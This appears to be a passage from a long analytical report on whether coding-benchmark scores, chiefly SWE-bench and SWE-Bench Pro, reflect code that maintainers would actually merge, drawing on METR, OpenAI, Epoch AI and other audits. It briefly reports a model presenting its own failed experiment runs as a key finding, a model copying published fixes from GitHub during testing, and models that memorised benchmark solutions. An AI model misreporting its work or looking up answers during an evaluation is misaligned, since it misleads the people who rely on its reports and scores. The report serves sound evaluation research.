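Averaged over the five models, test scores were 24.2 points higher than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps also give the average scores. If $A$ is the test score and $M$ the unadjusted acceptance rate,

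$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives $M \approx 23\%$ and $A \approx 58\%$. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged lies between the two corresponding rejection rates, 61% and 42%.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. The adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

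METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a passing patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the patch broke something else or didn't fix the issue, even though it had passed the tests. Stricter tests could catch many of these functional failures, but not the style problems.

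The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patch fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

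METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
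| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranked second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. The Spearman correlation between the time horizons based on tests and those based on maintainers' decisions is only about 0.46, so the tests may give the wrong ranking as well as the wrong level. But this is weak evidence, because there are only five models and the horizons are rough. SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so METR had to extrapolate beyond them, and it trusts only the overall size of the difference between the two sets of horizons.

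The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be chance, but it may be due more to the reviewers than to the projects, since pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer reviewing patches. A team that wants to know how many agent patches it could merge would have to review a sample by its own standards.

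### One attempt, no feedback

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas most human contributors revise their work after feedback. A one-sentence comment from a maintainer might be enough to get the documentation added or a function renamed. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

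The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every proposed change. These checks would normally report formatting errors before anyone read the code, so an agent could correct them. All the patches came from a single harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Some departures from normal practice hurt the agents, but removing debugging files and ignoring missing tests helped them. Maintainers' recognition of the reference patches could have hurt the agents. These patches are human fixes that are already part of each project, and if maintainers accepted some because they remembered them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

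### Whether merge rates are rising

METR's trend lines suggest that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores with the adjustment, and 15.5 points a year more slowly without it. By the same algebra as above, test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted approval by about 18.

METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error of the 9.6-point difference is 5.5 points, so chance could explain it. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend was reversed, with approval rising faster than test scores.

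Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that the merge rates show no improvement since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of METR's five merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It left out one LLM's rate at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and measured the error in predicting the missing rate.

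| Description | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One step | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

The post concludes that language models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. Its method can detect a trend in five points. When I applied it to the test scores, using the pass counts above and the models' release dates, a rising line did much better than a constant, with an error of about 0.003 compared with 0.026. So the improvement was less clear in merge rates than in test scores.

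But "no clear improvement" is a weaker claim than "no improvement". The typical errors of the three descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points, while each adjusted merge rate has a standard error of about 6 points. The description with the lowest error, a constant merge rate, also rules out the late-2024 jump that the post calls likely. Accept-or-reject verdicts also hide some progress, because a patch that fixes the bug in clumsy code is closer to mergeable than one that fails the tests. METR saw this shift from failed tests to clumsy code between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

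*Are LLMs not getting better?* also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, where readers raised other objections. One pointed out that some of the models METR tested weren't their developers' strongest, and that the series stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality. Another thought that harnesses had improved more steadily than models. METR's data couldn't show this, because all five models ran in the same harness.

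### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. Two other studies come close to the question without settling it.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. For issues that both models in a family had solved, it used two programs to scan the patches for security, reliability and maintenance problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 issues and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, but the scans found no significant difference in quality on the 71 that both solved. The result for the two DeepSeek models was similar.

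This gives the sceptics some support, but only on the quality of each patch. If maintainers accepted the same share of both models' passing patches, Opus 4.6 would still have 23% more merged fixes. The scans may also miss what maintainers care about. For most issues, one of the two programs reported no difference between the models' patches, and such a program can't assess whether code is organised the way a particular project's maintainers prefer.

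FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to grade patches by maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects and specified what a mergeable patch must do (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails one scores zero. Tests and other programs check some criteria, and a language model judges the rest.

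One task asks the agent to replace every printed warning in a C++ project with calls to a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves exactly as requested, and the patch would have passed ordinary tests. It still fails because, if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the warning will be split between two places.

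Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. The share of patches that cleared every blocker is at least as high as each score, since a passing patch can lose points for minor faults.

The low score on the hardest tasks therefore doesn't show that maintainers would reject 87% of a 2026 model's ordinary work. Maintainers also didn't review the agents' patches as part of the scoring. Lu and colleagues say that a project would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but this is a prediction that would need to be tested with a blind review like METR's. Cognition also sells its own coding agent.

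Agents that can search the internet, as in METR's pilot, may also find the real fix online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a revised version of the benchmark scores a run as zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### Unneeded edits

Reviewers often complain that agents change more than they need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured this in 7,660 test-passing patches from 18 recent models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They applied the same test to the developers' own patches.

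The patches came from SWE-bench Verified and from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. "Extra edits" in the table are unneeded blocks plus all changes to test files.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Agent patches | 6,728 | 932 |
| Code blocks needed, agents | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Code blocks needed, developers | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| Extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
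| Extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Most of the extra lines were therefore tests, which a maintainer might welcome. The agents' tests caught 68% of the small bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the code, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. All four passing patches in METR's pilot were missing tests, but this may be a smaller problem with newer models.

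By this measure, agents leave no more unneeded code than developers do. But the measure depends on the tests, which can still pass when a block that matters to users is removed. Under a stricter check that included behaviour the tests don't cover, agents went from 2.3 points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. That check uses the developer's patch as the standard of correct behaviour, which probably favours developers. The safest reading is that agents and developers leave similar amounts of unneeded code.

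Of the unneeded blocks of code that the researchers examined on SWE-bench Verified, 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on some unusual input. A reviewer has to read and think about every unneeded block.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it leaves. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Gemini left about 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks of code per task. Across the 18 models, the Spearman correlation between the share of tasks solved and the share of code that was needed was −0.10. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code.

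The study also provides evidence on METR's expectation that better prompting would help. When the researchers asked each model to justify every part of its patch and drop what it couldn't justify, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code. About a third of the code they dropped was needed under the stricter check, though dropping it broke fewer than 2% of the patches.

### Merge rates in real projects

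Agents now submit large numbers of pull requests to real projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. The raw merge figures can be misleading because nobody assigns the work at random, as Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) show in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* They collected 349,156 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access rights.

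Among pull requests opened by people or bots, projects merged 87.4% of those whose commits contained traces of an AI agent and 78.9% of those without such traces. Within the same project, however, the agent-assisted pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. Their overall merge rate can still be higher because agents do more of their work in projects that accept almost everything.

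An invented example shows the arithmetic. A hobby project merges 98% of human pull requests and 94% of agents', while a strict project merges 60% and 56%. Humans send half of their pull requests to each, but agents send 80% of theirs to the hobby project. The overall merge rates are then

$$0.5 \times 98 + 0.5 \times 60 = 79\% \text{ for humans}, \qquad 0.8 \times 94 + 0.2 \times 56 \approx 86\% \text{ for agents}.$$

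Agents come out 7 points ahead overall, although they do 4 points worse in both projects.

Barrak and colleagues found that pull requests openly submitted by agents were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones for the same type of change in the same project. The agents' work may have been lower in quality, or maintainers may have judged it more harshly because they knew it came from a machine. METR avoided the second possibility by hiding the source of each patch from its reviewers.

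Comparing within a project doesn't remove every kind of selection. Developers choose which jobs to give an agent and can throw away a bad patch before anyone else sees it, whereas METR's maintainers saw every patch that passed the tests. Some merges also reflect the reviewer's work as well as the agent's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that some succeeded only after feedback or after reviewers had added changes of their own.

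Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from five agents and found that some went unmerged because of incomplete fixes or failing tests, and others because of timing or the project's way of working. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes meant to make software faster. Among pull requests that no reviewer had formally approved, it found that projects merged 61% of those from humans but only 12% of those from agents. Many of the human ones were probably by developers who could merge their own work, and those merges would not be evidence of the code's quality.

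Maintainers also merge changes that don't work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* reports speed tests on 30 merged fixes: 18 delivered the claimed improvement on the main workload, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. For 17 of 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests to see which later needed another fix. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human merges needed a later fix, about 15% of agent merges would. At the time of merging, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so a stricter maintainer would have had little basis for rejecting them.

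## SWE-bench audits: how often the tests themselves are wrong

The tests in SWE-bench Verified often accept patches that don't fix the issue and reject patches that do. Stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed, and engineers working for OpenAI judged about 82 of the 500 tasks so flawed that a correct fix could easily fail. Maintainers may also turn down a patch that passes the tests because they dislike the code.

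### Thin tests and over-strict tests

A test that checks too little lets wrong patches pass. One task is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password must be passed as text, so the reference patch converts it. The hidden test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 patches from coding agents left out the conversion and still passed, although they fail if the password is stored as a number.

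An over-strict test rejects correct patches. In one scikit-learn issue, a user reports that a function's "copy" option does nothing. A developer could reasonably make the option work, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, including two version numbers. The project's developers settled on that wording in a discussion the agent never sees.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen SWE-bench, and it used the scikit-learn task to explain why. The developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% of them because their tests might reject valid fixes. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed this screening, so three reviewers per task had missed the errors described below.

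### Writing stricter tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find where new tests belonged in a project's test files and to write them. The researchers ran these tests on the reference patch and on the agents' patches. When the results differed, two researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had missed something. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both inputs, so an agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only one input had gaps.

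UTBoost found 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly marked as passing, 176 in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Some passed because the tests checked too little, and others because the program that reads the test logs treated a comment as the name of a test. Fixing that program exposed 79 of the 169 wrong passes in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-ABS goes further by attacking the tests deliberately:

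1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message.
2. A program works out which lines of code the patch affects, and GPT-5 writes tests for the lines that no test has run yet.
3. GPT-5 writes variants of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the reference patch.
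4. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The table compares the two sets of tests on the same 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The Spearman correlation is between the agents' old and new ranks.

| Added tests | Tasks where a patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average drop (points) | Spearman $\rho$ |
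|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 | 0.82 |

SWE-ABS rejected 19.78% of the patches. The top-scoring agent, TRAE, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The drop in rank exaggerates how far TRAE fell relative to the other agents, because the original top five were within 2.4 points of one another and the new leader is only 3.2 points ahead of TRAE.

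The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests were also faulty in 53, where they required something peculiar to the reference patch. They corrected those tests for the last row of the table and left the 53 tasks out of the row above. *SWE-ABS* calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The latter is still unknown. *SWE-ABS* sorts 100 rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), but has no category for correct patches that were wrongly rejected.

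### Patches that differ from the reference

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct. The issue may not specify what the program should do with an unusual input, or the reference patch may include a change that nobody asked for.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined how often such differences are faults. They took 877 passing patches from three agents and had a language model write tests that either the agent's patch or the reference patch would pass, but not both. These tests found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

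One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. When a user turned automatic evaluation off, SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates even if the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false errors but also let imaginary coordinates through.

Wang and colleagues found firmer evidence using tests written by people. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang's team also ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average.

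Together, these results give a range for the share of passing patches that are wrong. The generated tests found no difference for 23 of the 68 patches that failed the developers' tests, so those 23 come on top of the 260. If every undecided patch is correct, the share is

$$\frac{260 \times \tfrac{22}{77} + 23}{877} \approx 11\%,$$

and if every undecided patch is wrong, it is about 31%. The SWE-ABS figure of almost 20% falls inside this range, although it comes from different agents. A more precise answer would require someone to decide what the vague issues meant.

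### Audits of the tasks that agents fail

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid because the issue was unclear or the tests were too strict. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

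OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports more flaws. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests use a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions |
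| The tests check behaviour the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original pull request fixed three issues, but the agent sees only one of them |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI's figure amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's larger pool of tasks explains only part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate. Applying Brand and Denain's rate of 14 in 40 to all 138 tasks in that pool would give about 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the difference probably comes from stricter or better-informed reviewers.

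Neither audit provides much evidence about wrong passes, because both covered tasks that agents tend to fail, and agents are more likely to pass a task with thin tests. Brand and Denain acknowledge that thin tests could make the scores too high, so their 5% to 10% figure doesn't conflict with the much larger number of tasks with thin tests that SWE-ABS found.

### Contamination

OpenAI's second reason to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 was contamination, which occurs when models have seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. The code and release notes of SWE-bench's projects are public and likely to be in any large model's training data.

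OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new option called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

OpenAI looked for contamination in other models by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude reproduced a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini reproduced another fix from the task's ID alone. The tests show that all three models had memorized some solutions from their training data, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each one had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

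Contamination makes over-strict tests more harmful. A model that remembers the function name a test requires passes, while an equally capable model that chooses a different name fails. Stricter tests wouldn't help, because a remembered reference patch passes them too.

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix (*SWE-bench Verified*).

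### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. The tasks involve larger changes, and people added written requirements to each issue. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

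An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks audited). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken (34.1% of all tasks audited).

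OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories:

- Over-strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably guess.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In one task, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

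Only low-coverage tests let wrong patches pass, and the audit may have missed many of them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but they reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged. Tests can also be weak in SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, in which tests often barely checked the required behaviour. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. SWE-ABS also lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed.

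In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. About half of the 480 affected tasks had faults in the grading software or the test environment, and 141 had tests with unstated requirements. In one of these, an agent had to list a Mac app whose name it couldn't read. Agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repair added an instruction to remove ".app", and an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch confirmed that the new instructions were sufficient.

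Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version. Newer models account for some of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs clearly mattered. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any agent that Dan and colleagues tried before the repair, and all the leading agents now solve 15.

The 99.4% figure is weaker evidence that the patches are correct. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, but they added only one new check to the remaining tests, and one of the two audits behind the repairs covered only failed runs. The fixes are also older than the models, which may have memorized them. The new version does prevent agents from looking up answers. On the old version, a leading model copied published fixes from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them when the testers blocked the site.

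### How the two errors can cancel

As with WebJudge's mistakes, wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other, so a score can be accurate even if the tests are often wrong. SWE-ABS removed wrong passes, which cut TRAE's score on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 62.2%. OpenAI found serious flaws in about 16.4% of the tasks. In the extreme case where TRAE's patches for all of those tasks were correct but failed the tests, its true success rate would be $62.2 + 16.4 = 78.6\%$, almost the same as its original score. The tests probably rejected far fewer correct patches than that, but subtracting only the wrong passes can still make a score too low.

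Errors that cancel on average can still put agents in the wrong order. Suppose that two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues really fixed | 70 | 55 |
| Correct patches that fail | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 5 | 15 |
| Score | 60 | 65 |

The average score and the average number of issues fixed are both 62.5, but B ranks first even though it fixes 15 fewer issues than A. This could happen if A solves problems in its own way and uses names other than those the tests require, while B has memorized the required names and writes patches that handle only the reported case.

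If the tests made errors at the same rates for every agent, the order would usually survive, but the gaps between agents would shrink. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures come from Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, and rest on a language model's verdicts on 30 tasks. With those rates, an agent with a true success rate $T$ would score

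$$S = 0.76\,T + 0.085\,(1-T) = 0.085 + 0.675\,T.$$

A true lead of 10 points would shrink to less than 7 points in the scores. An agent that fixes 26% of the issues would score 26%, but one that fixes 70% would score 56%.

In practice the rates differ between agents. SWE-ABS rejected 21% of TRAE's passing patches but 16% of those from the agent originally in second place. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one agent led another by 7.2 points on the original tests. Running all the developers' tests reduced the lead to 6.4 points, and removing every patch that behaved differently from the reference reduced it to 2.2. That last criterion was too strict, since some of the removed patches were correct.

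The two errors also tend to affect different tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks whose tests had received only a basic check against the reference patch. Language models looked for errors, and the researchers counted only those confirmed by running the code. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Wrong passes were common at every level of difficulty and made up at least 26% of the model's distinct passing patches on tasks that had survived the audit.

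Dropping the tasks that no agent solves would therefore remove many over-strict tests but leave most of the thin ones, and scores would rise too far. In the two-agent example, correcting only the wrong failures would give A 75 and B 70, while correcting only the wrong passes would give A 55 and B 50. Either correction would put the agents in the right order but move their average score 10 points away from the true success rate.

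## Epoch AI and METR: benchmark scores against real work

Even a benchmark with perfect tests would not show whether the agents that score highest on it can do a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task they attempted from its own work. Two of the models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but 17 points apart on this work. Other evidence on real work varies. AI tools slowed programmers down in one trial, for example, while agents ported a large software project in 11 days.

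### How far benchmark results carry over to other tasks

Running one agent on eight common benchmarks costs about $800 in model fees, so developers would like to run fewer tasks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether part of a benchmark can stand in for the whole, using results from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The test that bears most on prediction works like this:

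1. Set aside every agent that uses a particular harness.
2. Using only the other agents' results, pick the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails say little about which agent is better.
3. Fit a formula that turns results on those tasks into a score for the full benchmark.
4. Apply the formula to the agents set aside, and compare their predicted scores and ranks with the real ones.

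The usual measure of how well predicted scores fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{formula}}}{D_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $D_{\text{formula}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real scores, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is what that sum would be if the prediction for every agent were the mean real score. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the mean. If three agents score 20%, 30% and 40%, and the formula predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the order is perfect but $R^2$ is −12.5.

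The result was similar on Online-Mind2Web. When Ndzomga held out a harness, $R^2$ was negative, so guessing the mean would have been more accurate, but the Spearman correlation stayed above 0.90. That benchmark's data covered 22 agents in only two harnesses, so Ndzomga had to fit the formula on one harness and predict results in the other. Across all eight benchmarks, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly when the harness was new.

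Those correlations look stronger than they are, because the full score includes the tasks used to predict it. Suppose the subset is half the benchmark, and agents' scores on the two halves vary equally and correlate at $r$. The correlation between one half and the whole is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

Two unrelated halves would give 0.71. A correlation of 0.90 with the whole needs a correlation of only 0.62 between the halves.

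Rankings carry over less well from one benchmark to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts from the nine benchmarks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which include Online-Mind2Web and τ-bench's airline tasks. It estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the agents or models being ranked. On a single benchmark, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone. A leaderboard that reliably ranks complete agents on tasks like its own can therefore be a poor guide to which model would do best in another harness. Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

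To rank models across varied kinds of work, a tester does better with a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from nine. These two figures also show how much of a model's advantage is peculiar to a benchmark. Set the variance of the models' general ability to 1. Reliability is then $1/(1+E)$, where $E$ is the variance of everything else that affects the order, so $E$ is about 1.27 with one benchmark and 0.33 with nine. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks divides only the benchmark-specific part, $B$, by nine and leaves the rest, $C$, as it was:

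$$B + C = 1.27, \qquad \frac{B}{9} + C = 0.33.$$

This gives $B \approx 1.06$, so models differ about as much in how well they suit a particular benchmark as in general ability. A reliability of 0.44 also implies a correlation of roughly 0.44 between models' results on two different benchmarks, in line with the Spearman correlation of 0.54 between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

Neither analysis is evidence about real work. In Ndzomga's test, the subset and the full benchmark share the same tasks, environment and grader. If the test suite passed bad patches, it would do so in both, and their results would still agree. Hardy and colleagues include different benchmarks, but they point out that a result that carries over to other benchmark-like tasks may still not represent real use.

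### Epoch AI's tasks and its standard for employees

Epoch AI's work began when researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger collection of tasks, and in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

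The score is the share of items met on a rubric that lists what Epoch AI would require from an employee doing the same task. At 100%, Epoch AI would be willing to automate the task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the October round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

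One of the mistakes shows why a person has to check the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one.

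In November, Hong reported results for newer models, again graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so asking a model to check its own draft might not help.

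These scores can be compared with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart report the October index scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the score for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Rubric items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
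| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same between the rounds, the newer Claude gained 8 points on the index and 17 on the work, while the newer GPT gained about 5 on the index and nothing on the work. A company choosing between the November models by benchmark results would have had no reason to prefer the one that did much better on the work.

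Some benchmarks resemble real work even less. Epoch AI also tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that takes long stretches of planning and clicking, and suggests that models that do well at it may be better able to do computer-based work. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. But the game has fixed rules and a clear result, and the model did worst at Epoch AI on tasks that had neither.

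### How much the Epoch AI result can show

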